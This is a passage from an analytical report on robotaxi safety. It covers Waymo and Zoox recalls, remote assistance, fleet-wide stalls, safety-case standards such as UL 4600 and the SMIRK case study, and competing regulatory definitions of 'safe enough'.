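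Waymo's trouble with roadworks is more worrying because it recurred. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cars that drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April, and seven that drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on one day in May. Waymo gives two causes, which may have acted together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Distribution shift could explain the first cause, while the second is a matter of priorities, as with the school buses.

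Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated its software and returned to freeways in late June. Its cars had eight more incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. That is 11 in 40 days, compared with the 13 that Waymo listed over 38 days in the spring. The update hadn't solved the problem, but the rate per mile could still have fallen, because Waymo had expanded its freeway service by the autumn and the two counts may not use the same definition.

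California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* reports that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in all its US markets. No one was hurt when the cars drove into closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. California acted because of how the cars failed and because the failure recurred, without waiting for an injury rate. People on foot in a closed lane have little protection from a car at freeway speed, so a road worker could have died while the state waited for that data.

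### Police, fire crews and ambulances

Emergency scenes are difficult for automated cars because the usual rules stop applying. A police officer may wave traffic through a red light or stop it at a green one. On May 8, 2026, a Waymo obeyed an officer's signal to stop at a junction. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car-news post on AutoSpies about Waymo's recall filing, reports that crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

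Besides tracking the hidden officer's position, the software had to keep obeying the officer's instruction, which nearly any human driver would do without thinking. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, six months after the crash.

The problem has occurred before and at more than one company. In her IEEE Spectrum article, Cummings describes Cruise cars driving through firefighting scenes and over fallen power lines. One firefighter had to break a Cruise car's window to get the car out of the way. More recently, a Waymo drove through a standoff where Los Angeles police were holding a suspect at gunpoint. In November 2026, another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic so officers could clear debris, until an officer steered into its path (Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*).

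In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison rejected the industry's usual explanation, writing that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and that a car that can't respond to them has a "functional insufficiency" (NHTSA). Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) presents Waymo as his real target and lists blocked ambulances and fire crews among his examples. If a robotaxi holds up an ambulance for three minutes and the patient dies in hospital, federal crash data will not include the incident because there was no collision.

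### When many cars stop at once

One stalled robotaxi is a nuisance that other drivers can usually get around. Suppose a fleet of 100 cars averages one stall per car per year. The city would have about two stalls a week if they were independent, but if one fault stopped every car together, it would have a single event a year that may close several main roads. The number of stalls per mile is the same in both cases, so we can't use that rate to distinguish them.

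A fleet can stop together because its cars share software, a data connection or a group of remote assistants. Cummings describes a group of 20 Cruise cars that lost contact with their operations centre and caused a huge traffic jam. Engadget attributes the Wuhan stoppage to a system malfunction but doesn't identify the component that failed. The case therefore shows that many cars can stop at once, but it gives engineers elsewhere little to check in their own systems.

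More is known about the failure in San Francisco in December 2025, when a large power cut turned off traffic lights and many Waymos stopped at junctions or in the middle of them. Waymo suspended its service. The company said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm. The cars got through most of the dark lights, but they sent so many requests at once that the answers came late.

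A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Waymo later reported having about 70 assistants on duty at a time. Suppose all 70 serve 800 cars in one city and take 30 seconds per answer, so they can give 140 answers a minute. If each car asks for help once an hour, about 13 requests arrive every minute and hardly any car waits. If the traffic lights fail and every car needs an answer after every two minutes of driving, the assistants can still give only 140 answers a minute, so each car gets one every 5.7 minutes (800 / 140). It drives for two of those minutes and blocks a junction for the other 3.7.

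The company could hire more assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Or it could let the cars cross without confirmation, which would clear the junctions but remove a check the company had considered worthwhile. Crash rates from normal days don't help with this choice, because the assistants are never overloaded on those days.

### Remote assistance in practice

Remote assistants did varied work in these cases. After the Santa Monica crash, one called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. Zoox's remote worker got a car out of a fire scene. As part of its construction-zone remedy, Waymo gave its assistants more ways to help a car that has entered a construction zone. In the Austin case, though, the car had stopped legally and the assistant caused it to pass illegally.

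Even very accurate assistants will sometimes give a wrong answer. If a fleet sends 1,000 questions a week about school buses and 99.9% of the answers are correct, one car a week acts on a wrong answer. In Austin, the car could have safely stayed where it was. Waymo could program its cars to require a second opinion before driving past anything that might be a loading school bus. That would mean longer waits and more work for the assistants, who were overloaded in San Francisco the month before.

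In March 2026, Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance. In his letter, Markey (2026) called robotaxis "complex, human-assisted driving systems" and said the companies avoided full transparency about the role humans play. The Austin case partly supports him, because an outsider who watched the bus's video without the NTSB's account would have blamed the software.

### Are these cases warnings or exceptions?

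Cummings sees failures like these as evidence that the software lacks judgement. Her clearest example is a Cruise car that stopped halfway through a left turn in June 2022. It had predicted that an oncoming car would turn, although that car was going too fast to turn. The oncoming car hit it, and people in both vehicles were injured. The Waymo that stopped following the directions of an officer it could no longer detect also fits her argument well.

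Other cases fit it less well. The San Antonio car detected the water, but Waymo's software slowed the car instead of stopping it. The school-bus fault came from a conflict between two aims, one of which was to stay out of the way of buses. Programmers make mistakes like these in ordinary software too. Machine learning may make them harder to foresee, since retraining a model can change behaviour that nobody meant to change, but these investigations don't show that machine learning caused most of the failures.

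Critics have a stronger case when they argue, as Koopman does, that crash rates leave out such failures, an objection Waymo can't answer by driving more miles without a crash. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* makes the same objection to IIHS's study and adds cars parked in bike lanes to the failures left out.

The industry's defenders reply that a company can correct a mistake in all its cars at once, while each human driver has to learn separately. The recalls give some indication of how quickly companies make such corrections.

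| Fault | First known event | Update complete | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy smoke (Zoox) | June 20, 2026 | July 15, 2026 | 25 |
| Stopped school buses (Waymo) | September 22, 2025 | November 17, 2025 | 56 |
| Freeway construction zones (Waymo) | April 11, 2026 | June 29, 2026 | 79 |
| Officers' hand signals (Waymo) | May 8, 2026 | November 6, 2026 | 182 |

Software updates have a real advantage, since no one could retrain millions of human drivers in six months. But updates can also spread faults just as efficiently, as when Waymo's August 2025 release introduced the same fault into thousands of cars within weeks. An update also fixes only the cause that engineers have identified, and after two of these four updates the cars kept doing what the recall was supposed to stop.

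Defenders also argue that vivid cases make rare failures seem common. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that a collection of incidents can't measure risk by itself, because the number of reports depends on how often the system fails per mile, how widely people use it, and how likely someone is to notice and report a failure. They studied 75 self-driving car incidents in a public database, which had generated 565 media reports, about 7.5 each. The reports arrived 170 days late on average. A reader could easily mistake a rise in coverage for a rise in failures.

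Fleet growth has a similar effect. Waymo's recalls covered 3,067 cars in December 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026, so incidents would have risen by nearly half even if each car had failed as often as before. Abraham and colleagues suggest that experts combine mileage, incident reports and their own knowledge to judge whether a type of failure is rare, spreading or under control. For Waymo's school bus incidents, even that rough judgement would be hard to reach from the public record because NHTSA's total is secret.

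A single case can still disprove a claim that something can't happen, and it can show engineers what to look for in their recordings. Once they know the mechanism, they can search for every occasion when the same conditions arose and count how often the car failed. Zoox did part of this after the fire and found no second event. That result would be reassuring if its cars had encountered heavy smoke a thousand times, but not if they had encountered it only once, because they would then have failed every time.

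## Safety cases for learned components

A reader needs to know how often Zoox's cars had encountered smoke to judge its search for similar smoke failures. A safety case documents such conditions. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment.

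*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car stops for pedestrians". Evidence is a test result or other record that people have reason to trust. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases, according to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025).

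### When nothing has broken

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for functional safety, covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a loose connector, a corrupted memory chip or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. The worse the rating, the stricter the requirements for development.

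Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The camera records her and the computer carries out every calculation correctly, but the network doesn't detect her. No part has malfunctioned, so engineers who look only for malfunctions will find nothing to repair.

The usual software checks don't help much with neural networks. With ordinary code, engineers can trace each requirement to the lines that implement it and check that their tests run every line. A network runs nearly the same lines for every image, so a single photograph of an empty street could exercise almost all of them. Paterson and colleagues conclude that established software assurance methods don't apply to learned components, because developers replace the detailed specification with a set of examples. ISO 26262 still applies to the brakes, the wiring and the computer that runs the network.

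Removing the driver also changes the hazard ratings. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) assesses a pedestrian-braking system called SMIRK and rates a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver could still brake. Nobody could do that in a driverless car, so a safety case for driver assistance doesn't carry over to a robotaxi, even if both use the same network.

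Three newer documents cover more of the ways in which a car could hurt the pedestrian behind the van.

| Document | Edition | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Malfunctions | A fault freezes the camera image |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Harm from a system that works as designed | Low sun hides her from a working camera, or nobody specified that people can stand behind vans |
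| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, December 2024 | Errors of AI components | The network misses her because its training data contained few wheelchair users |
| UL 4600 | Third, March 2023 | The whole safety case for a vehicle without a human supervisor | The company never considered what happens if nobody cleans the camera |

ISO 21448 sets out a cycle in which engineers test the scenarios they know to be hazardous, then search for ones they don't yet know about. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the system and start again. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks, such as stickers that make a network misread a stop sign.

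ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, concentrates on machine learning. It describes properties of AI systems that a company can use to support a safety claim. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. Nolte and colleagues point out that the document assumes engineers have already analysed the whole car, and that it requires a traceable link from the car's safety requirements to the network's without explaining how to make one. For example, an engineer who knows that the car mustn't hit pedestrians still has to work out how many pedestrians its detector may miss.

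UL 4600 covers everything else that affects safety, including maintenance and the people who interact with the vehicle. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), introduced long lists of prompts, which are topics a safety case should address. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added trucks and was still the latest in June 2026.

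### A small safety case for pedestrian detection

Borg and colleagues note that standards like these leave each company to collect its evidence and argue that it is sufficient. Researchers at the University of York developed a method for this called AMLAS, first set out in Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Its six stages are defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, preparing data, training the model, testing it, and putting it into the car. At each stage, engineers fill in a template for the argument and collect the evidence for it.

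In an invented example, a robotaxi drives at up to 25 mph on the mapped streets of one city, day and night, in dry weather and rain. Once every 1,000 miles, a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead. According to the earlier braking calculation, the car stops in time if the brakes come on within 0.2 seconds. Planning and applying the brakes take half of that time, which leaves 0.1 seconds for the detector. The company decides to accept one late detection per 10 million miles, or 1 in 10,000 of these encounters.

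| Step | Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A detector that is late in no more than 1 in 10,000 encounters makes the car safe enough for pedestrians | The time limit follows from the braking distance, and the company has set the acceptable rate | Hazard analysis, brake tests |
| Data | The recordings represent the operating domain | They include every condition on the engineers' list, with correct labels | Number of recordings for each condition, label checks |
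| Model | The engineers chose the model best able to meet the requirement | They compared models on late detections rather than average precision | Training records |
| Test | The model meets the requirement with people it hasn't seen before | A worse model would be unlikely to pass | Results on recordings held back from training |
| Road | The other four claims stay true in service | Monitoring would reveal a change | Near misses, checked samples of recordings |

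The rest of the car needs its own argument, and every step of this one can fail.

The requirement may omit a danger. SMIRK's developers required it to detect people only if they were upright, so their safety case doesn't cover anyone sitting or lying on the road. Cruise's dragging crash and Zoox's recall both concerned a person on the ground. In a similar example from Paterson and colleagues, a detector might read a traffic sign correctly but put it in the wrong place, so a car on a motorway stops for a sign meant for the exit. A requirement that counted only detections would not cover this error. SMIRK's developers also required it to place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position.

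The claim about data is the weakest of the five. Engineers can compare their recordings only with a list of conditions they wrote themselves. If nobody thought to list people carrying mattresses, the data can match the whole list and still include no such people. The list also grows very quickly when conditions combine. Ten conditions with four possible values each, such as four kinds of weather and four kinds of street, produce more than a million combinations. The engineers therefore have to assume that a detector that works in rain and works in darkness will also work in rain at night.

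SMIRK's developers avoided most of this problem by choosing a tiny operating domain. SMIRK works only in a simulator, on a rural road in clear daylight with the sun overhead, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The developers wrote scripts that moved eight human figures across or along the road at set speeds, angles and distances, producing 616 scenes per figure and 4,928 in all. Even so, the simulator had no girls or female road workers. The car also stood still in every scene, although SMIRK is supposed to work at up to 70 km/h. Keeping the car still may not matter in a simulator with perfect images, but a real camera on a moving car produces blur.

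No real city is so simple, and even Waymo's systematic search for possible conflicts had missed some kinds.

Engineers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best score. The formula for that score determines how many false alarms are worth one missed pedestrian, so engineers can make this choice without meaning to. Borg and colleagues list this among the main lessons of their project and say the whole team has to agree on the formula. The choice was hard for SMIRK because they judged that braking unnecessarily could also kill someone and that the driver could do almost nothing to prevent it.

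Misses in successive images are related, so testers have to count encounters rather than images. The robotaxi's detector would need 30,000 independent encounters without a late detection to support the claim at 95% confidence, according to the zero-failure formula used earlier for miles.

A detector could pass this test and still exceed the limit on the road. If 2% of the test encounters happened on rainy nights, there were only 600 of them, and having no late detections in 600 encounters can't rule out a true rate of 1 in 200. If that were the true rate, and rainy nights made up 10% of encounters in winter, the detector would be late in at least 1 of every 2,000 encounters that season, which is five times the limit. The test result therefore depends on the data claim again, because it applies to the road only if the test has the same mix of conditions.

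SMIRK's targets were much lower. Its detector had to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy. In 99% of five-image sequences, it could miss a pedestrian in at most one image. The second rule is stricter than the first if misses are independent, because a detector that missed pedestrians in 7% of images at random would meet it in only about 96% of sequences. But the second rule allows any number of misses in 1% of sequences. If each of those sequences led to a late detection, the robotaxi would exceed its limit a hundredfold.

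A detector that passes its tests can also fail once engineers connect it to the rest of the car. SMIRK uses the camera only after its radar has predicted a collision within four seconds. The car then brakes only if the detector finds a pedestrian, a second learned model classifies the image as similar to the training data, and a set of rules detects nothing physically impossible. If each of these four steps passed 99% of real pedestrians, independently of the others, the car would brake for only 96% of them. The developers added the second model to stop the car from braking for strange objects, but it might also reject a real person in unfamiliar clothes.

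A car on the road can't log a pedestrian it never detected, so the company needs another way to find misses, such as a second sensor, a near miss or people who check samples of the recordings. It also has to know the conditions in which each miss happened. Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day results to other conditions and found that even a few could make performance look noticeably better where data were scarce. If the software wrongly added 20 people from clear days, 13 of them detected, to the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, the share detected there would appear to rise from 23% to 43%.

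### Published safety cases

SMIRK probably has the most open safety case of any learned driving component. Borg and colleagues released the software, 185 gigabytes of labelled data and all 34 pieces of evidence that the AMLAS method calls for. They believed this was the first complete use of the method by people who hadn't developed it. Anyone can check whether the evidence supports a claim, which isn't possible with a commercial robotaxi.

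But Borg and colleagues also warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle. One reason for caution is that they tested it for false alarms with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, while a real street has statues, posters and shop mannequins. They acknowledge that simulated data are especially weak for testing for false alarms. They also left out deliberate attacks and didn't examine how SMIRK would work alongside a car's other driver-assistance features. If a single component needs 34 pieces of evidence for an empty country road, a complete robotaxi will need a safety case so large that few reviewers will be able to read all of it.

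AMLAS wasn't designed to address some questions about newer driving models. Paterson and colleagues say it is mainly for conventional learned components rather than large language models. Vision-language-action models combine the two, taking in camera images and written instructions and producing driving actions and explanations in words.

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, built a safety case for one of these models, SimLingo. They were most concerned that a passenger might give it a dangerous instruction, such as to reverse when someone is behind the car. They listed nine situations, including junctions, overtaking and reversing, and considered what dangerous and safe instructions could lead to in each. From this they made two reusable outlines, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that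 it accepts safe ones. The second is needed because a car that refused every instruction would never reach its destination.

This is useful progress because earlier methods did not account for passengers' instructions, but the safety case applies only to a car in the CARLA simulator. The same instruction can be safe or dangerous depending on who is nearby, so a model that fails to detect a person behind the car may accept an instruction to reverse. The argument about instructions therefore depends on an argument about perception and shares its data problems. People can also phrase an instruction in countless ways, so the nine situations considered are few. The model's explanations may reassure passengers, but even sensible explanations are weak evidence of safe driving unless tests show that they match what determined the steering.

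### Waymo's safety case

Waymo says it uses the methods in its safety case to judge whether its cars are ready to drive, and uses crash data only to confirm their performance afterwards. This order makes sense because a new release has no crash record.

Outsiders have been able to examine parts of the evidence.

| Part of the evidence | What outsiders can see | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
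| Crashes | Lists of crashes, and mileage by location | The mileage itself |
| Simulated conflicts | The method, the number of conflicts and the rule for passing | How many collisions the software had |
| Perception | Selected recordings and descriptions of the sensors | How often the system misses pedestrians in each condition |
| Remote assistance | Staffing, delays and the conclusion of an outside audit | How often cars ask for help |

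Waymo has published more than its competitors, but it omits the details an outsider would most want when checking a claim against its evidence.

TÜV SÜD's audit of remote assistance also shows how much an audit's findings depend on what the auditor is asked to examine. Its favourable finding is compatible with the assistant's mistake about the school bus in Austin, because assistants in a well-run programme can still give wrong answers. An audit of procedures is evidence that a company works carefully, but someone still has to measure how often the assistants' answers are right.

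An auditor could learn more by picking a few claims and asking for all the evidence for them. For a claim about detecting pedestrians on rainy nights, the auditor would ask for the number of test encounters, the number of late detections, and a random sample of recordings to check the labels. Waymo could provide this without revealing its neural network. It has commercial reasons to publish less than SMIRK's developers, who had no competitors and no passengers who might sue them.

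### Bias, numbers and updates

People who set out to argue that a car is safe are likely to notice the evidence that it is. The method that Yu and colleagues propose has this weakness. Engineers first analyse hazards, which makes them consider what could go wrong. They then divide the claim that the system is safe enough into smaller claims and search the system's documents for evidence to support each one. They may find that a claim has no evidence, but the method doesn't require them to look for evidence against it. The reviewers of SMIRK's safety case weren't independent, since they came from the organisations that wrote it.

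Its defenders can reply that review worked anyway. SMIRK's reviewers noticed that the requirements didn't mention pedestrians' size or appearance, and the developers added both. UL 4600's prompts similarly make a company consider topics it might prefer to skip. And a company without a safety case still believes that its car is safe, but gives critics no written reasoning to challenge. These are good reasons to write a safety case, though they don't remove the bias. Lee and colleagues propose that a government body or accredited outsider check each safety case, which would help more if the checker also had to try to prove the case wrong.

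A second objection is that safety cases can contain precise numbers with little justification. SMIRK's 93% accuracy target came from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues then tested whether the target suited their system, but they did not derive it from the number of injuries people would accept.

Confidence calculations can be just as fragile. Herd and colleagues' test data contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. Their method estimated the chance of detecting such a truck at 33%, a figure that comes entirely from the starting assumption of 50%. They report it with very high uncertainty and rightly treat it as a sign that the detector needs more testing. The danger is that someone will copy the 33% into a summary without the uncertainty.

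In another example, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used simulated drives to learn the conditions in which a self-parking car is safe. Two of their rules apply to the same light, visibility and sun conditions. One puts every speed above about 44 km/h outside the safe range, while the other puts speeds above about 57 km/h inside it if the rain stays below a set limit. The rules therefore contradict each other at 60 km/h in light rain. The general approach may still be sound, but the numbers and rules a program produces aren't necessarily reliable.

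Doubts about separate claims also add up. If a company is 95% confident in each of the five claims about the robotaxi's detector, its confidence that all five are true could be as low as 75%. Herd and colleagues say that the industry doesn't usually have complete statistics for a whole car, and instead combines numbers for some components with reasoning in words for the rest. That seems more honest than a single figure, as long as readers can tell which parts rest on judgement.

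Updates are the third problem, because a safety case describes one version of the software. According to Lee and colleagues, safety cases in older industries largely stay fixed until the next design change or round of certification. AI systems change much more often, sometimes because an outside supplier alters a model without notice. Such unannounced changes are less of a danger for cars, because a company can store a fixed copy of the model and test it before release.

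The company still has to decide which claims to check again. Claims about what the whole car does need new tests after every significant update, whichever component it changed. Waymo's school-bus fault shows why repeating only the changed component's tests isn't enough. The cars still detected the buses, so a new test of detection would have found nothing. But the claim that a car stays stopped for a school bus became false. That claim depended on both the updated predictions and an older rule.

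A safety case can also go out of date when conditions change, even if the software hasn't. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's proposed running estimate of reliability could let a car slow down when it enters conditions for which there is little evidence. Over months, a method like Herd and colleagues' could update the figures for each condition. Nolte and colleagues say that a company must reconsider its case when events contradict an assumption, and that a good safety culture allows it to ground the fleet in severe cases. Someone has to set the threshold for grounding the fleet in advance, because a company with paying passengers has a strong reason to wait for more data.

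### Specifying safe behaviour

Koopman blames machine learning for much of this difficulty. Nolte and colleagues quote a slide in which he wrote that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". The Vee is a traditional engineering process in which a team works down from requirements to detailed design and code, then up through tests that match each level. A team that follows it carefully has good reason to expect a safe system before testing begins, and the tests then check that expectation. A learned component has no detailed design to check, so the safety argument has to rely much more on tests.

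Nolte and colleagues reply that the process also fails in the open world, where no list of situations is complete. They recommend that engineers first decide how the car should behave in each situation, without considering whether the software is learned. One analysis of the pedestrian behind the van can then serve all the standards, whether the cause of a collision is a broken camera, low sun or a poor network. The people who collect training data can also use the analysis to decide what to label.

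The failures described earlier partly support each side. A better specification might have kept the Waymo from driving into floodwater it had already detected. For a detector that misses most people in fog, the specification is clear, but the network doesn't meet it. SMIRK's developers removed nearly all the uncertainty of the open world and still needed a large body of evidence for a learned detector on an empty road. Both problems are real, but the specification has to come first, because a test can only show that a network meets the requirements someone thought to write.

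The specification also depends on what a company counts as harm. Nolte and colleagues note that ISO 26262 and many other standards define risk in terms of physical harm, while broader definitions include obstructing emergency crews. A company using the narrow definition could support every claim in a thorough safety case without considering whether its cars block ambulances.

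## How safe is safe enough, and who decides

A safety case explains why a car is safe enough, but someone still has to decide how much harm is acceptable. Regulators and researchers use four main standards, and a fleet can meet two of them and fail the other two.

### One fleet, four standards

The simplest standard is that a fleet should crash less than the average human driver. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a stricter standard compares the fleet with a careful and competent driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and the United Nations rules of June 2026 both use the stricter standard.

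Positive risk balance requires a fleet to cause less harm overall than the human drivers it replaces. A German government ethics commission used the idea in 2017. Taken literally, the requirement includes harm from any extra traffic, which a crash rate per mile leaves out.

The fourth standard is that no group should face an unreasonable risk. Under the draft safety principles that Britain's Department for Transport published in *Automated vehicles* (2026), self-driving cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

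Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives 100 million miles in a city and its crashes injure 200 people, 45 of them cyclists. Average drivers would have injured 300 people over that distance, 30 of them cyclists, and careful drivers would have injured 180. Some of the robotaxis' miles are driven empty or replace bus trips, so the fleet replaces only 80 million miles of human driving.

| Standard | Injuries compared | Verdict | What would change the verdict |
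|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the average driver | 200 against 300 | Pass | Average drivers injuring fewer than 200 |
| As good as a careful and competent driver | 200 against 180 | Fail | Careful drivers injuring 200 or more |
| Positive risk balance | 200 against 240 | Pass | The fleet replacing less than 67 million miles of human driving |
| No unreasonable risk to any group | 45 cyclists against 30 | Fail, on most readings | A regulator deciding that the increase is reasonable |

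The second verdict depends on the assumption that careful drivers injure 40% fewer people than average drivers. If the true figure were 30%, careful drivers would injure 210 people and the fleet would pass. Nobody has the mileage data to tell which figure is right.

People who agree on all the numbers could still disagree about whether the added risk to cyclists is acceptable. The fleet injures 15 more cyclists than average drivers would, but 115 fewer other people. Someone who cares only about the total would accept that. A cyclist could answer that she never agreed to take on more risk so that other people would be safer. Her argument is strongest if the company could correct the fault, because then it could prevent the 115 injuries without causing the extra 15.

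A regulator also needs enough miles of data to notice the problem. A fleet no more dangerous to cyclists than average drivers would have less than a 1% chance of injuring 45 or more cyclists over 100 million miles. Over 10 million miles, the invented fleet would injure four or five cyclists and average drivers would injure about three, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

Partly for this reason, the Department for Transport decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. It expects early British fleets to be too small to produce statistically significant results, and it says some police forces' collision records are unreliable. Collision figures are also available only after the cars are on the road. The draft principles therefore describe behaviour that assessors can test beforehand, such as anticipating hazards, obeying the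 Highway Code and following instructions from emergency crews.

A fleet won't necessarily be as safe as careful drivers just because each car behaves like one, although the department assumes it will. A car could pass every test involving cyclists and still fail to detect one cyclist in 10,000. Tests of behaviour are better at catching faults that barely affect crash rates, such as passing a stopped school bus.

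"Careful and competent" is also vague. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete definition for automated lane-keeping systems, based on a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. In an earlier British consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful-and-competent standard and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that self-driving cars could meet this one.

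### The cost of waiting

A strict standard keeps dangerous cars off the road, but it can also delay cars that would save lives. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated the harm from that delay in *The Enemy of Good: Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* (2017). They compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Their model covered 500 scenarios for how the cars might be introduced, adopted and improved.

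Allowing self-driving cars on the road when they are 10% safer than the average human driver could prevent thousands of American road deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. In the long term, waiting didn't reduce deaths in any scenario, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Kalra calls waiting for flawless cars "a clear example of the perfect being the enemy of the good", though few critics in this debate ask for flawless cars.

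Part of the advantage comes from assuming that cars improve faster once they are on the road. In an invented example, driverless cars do a tenth of the driving in the United States, where about 36,000 people die on the roads each year. They would prevent 360 deaths a year if they were 10% safer than average, and 3,240 if they were 90% safer. Waiting ten years for the 90% car would save nobody in that time. Allowing the 10% car now would save 3,600 lives over the same ten years if the cars never improved, and 9,360 if experience on the road made them 90% safer after eight years.

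An early disaster could reverse the result. Suppose that after ten years a series of deaths leads the first country to halve its use of driverless cars, just as the second introduces them for a tenth of its driving. The first country would then save 1,620 fewer lives a year than the second and lose its lead in less than six years.

Steven Shladover argues in Scientific American that people won't get the safety benefits of self-driving cars until the industry earns their trust. Past failures only partly support his argument. Cruise never recovered after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, but Waymo went on to expand in the same city. The damage fell mainly on Cruise, though a worse failure might set back the whole industry.

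It would also be very hard to show that a car is 10% safer. By the formula in Kalra's earlier work with Susan Paddock, a fleet would have to drive about 51 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing a 10% lower death rate. A regulator would have to rely on injury data, simulation or a safety case instead, and a car that seemed 10% safer might be more dangerous than the average driver.

Other measures may save more lives. When NHTSA required better automatic emergency braking on new cars in 2024, it estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year, the same number that the 10% car in the example would save. In November 2026, it proposed moving the deadline for most carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031 (Jacob, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*). NHTSA said the systems still didn't reliably prevent collisions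 at high speed or in poor light.

Streetsblog USA favours public transport and cites the researcher Todd Litman's finding that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. A country can improve its buses and braking systems and still allow driverless cars, so these alternatives weaken RAND's argument only if driverless cars take money, passengers or political attention from them.

More traffic could also cancel the benefits. If a fleet's crash rate is lower than the human rate by a fraction r, and it drives m miles for every mile of human driving it replaces, the number of crashes changes by a factor of

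(1 − r) × m

If Waymo's crash rate is 68% lower than human drivers', as IIHS estimates, its cars would have to drive about 3.1 miles (1 / 0.32) for every human-driven mile they replaced to have the same number of crashes. For a car that is only 10% safer, 11% more driving would cancel the whole benefit.

A ratio of 3.1 is high but possible. A fleet that carries passengers for half its miles drives two miles for every passenger mile. If a third of those passenger miles replaced walking, transit or trips nobody would otherwise have made, the ratio would be 3.0, and a 68% lower crash rate would cut crashes by only 4%. If every ride replaced a conventional taxi ride, the ratio would be much closer to 1, because taxis also drive empty. Streetsblog USA mentions a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft drivers do.

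RAND's argument is therefore much stronger for a fleet with an advantage as large as Waymo's than for a car that is barely better than average. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road-safety offices, applies similar reasoning to Waymo. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), he says the standard should be "progress, not perfection" and that officials should rely on data from millions of miles rather than react to a single viral video.

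### Who has to prove what

The company supplies most of the evidence everywhere, but governments differ in whether anyone checks it before the cars carry passengers.

| Place | What the company supplies before deployment | Who checks it | What happens after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Its own certification that the vehicle meets general safety standards | Nobody in advance, unless the vehicle needs an exemption | The company reports crashes, and NHTSA can seek a recall |
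| California | A record of supervised and then driverless testing | The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | The company reports mileage and failures, and the DMV can restrict its permit |
| Britain (not yet fully in force) | Evidence that the car can drive safely and legally by itself | The approval authority and the Transport Secretary | The government reviews the fleet's safety every year |
| UN type approval (from 2027) | A safety case, credible tests and an audited safety management system | A national approval authority | The company monitors its cars and reports serious incidents |
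| China (2023 pilot rules) | Test results and a safety assessment | National ministries, with the host city | The operator monitors its cars and reports crashes |

#### The United States

Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but none tests how well an automated driving system handles traffic. In November 2026, Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?* reported that federal regulators still hadn't set clear national safety rules for autonomous vehicles. In practice, the company decides when its car is ready, unless a state intervenes.

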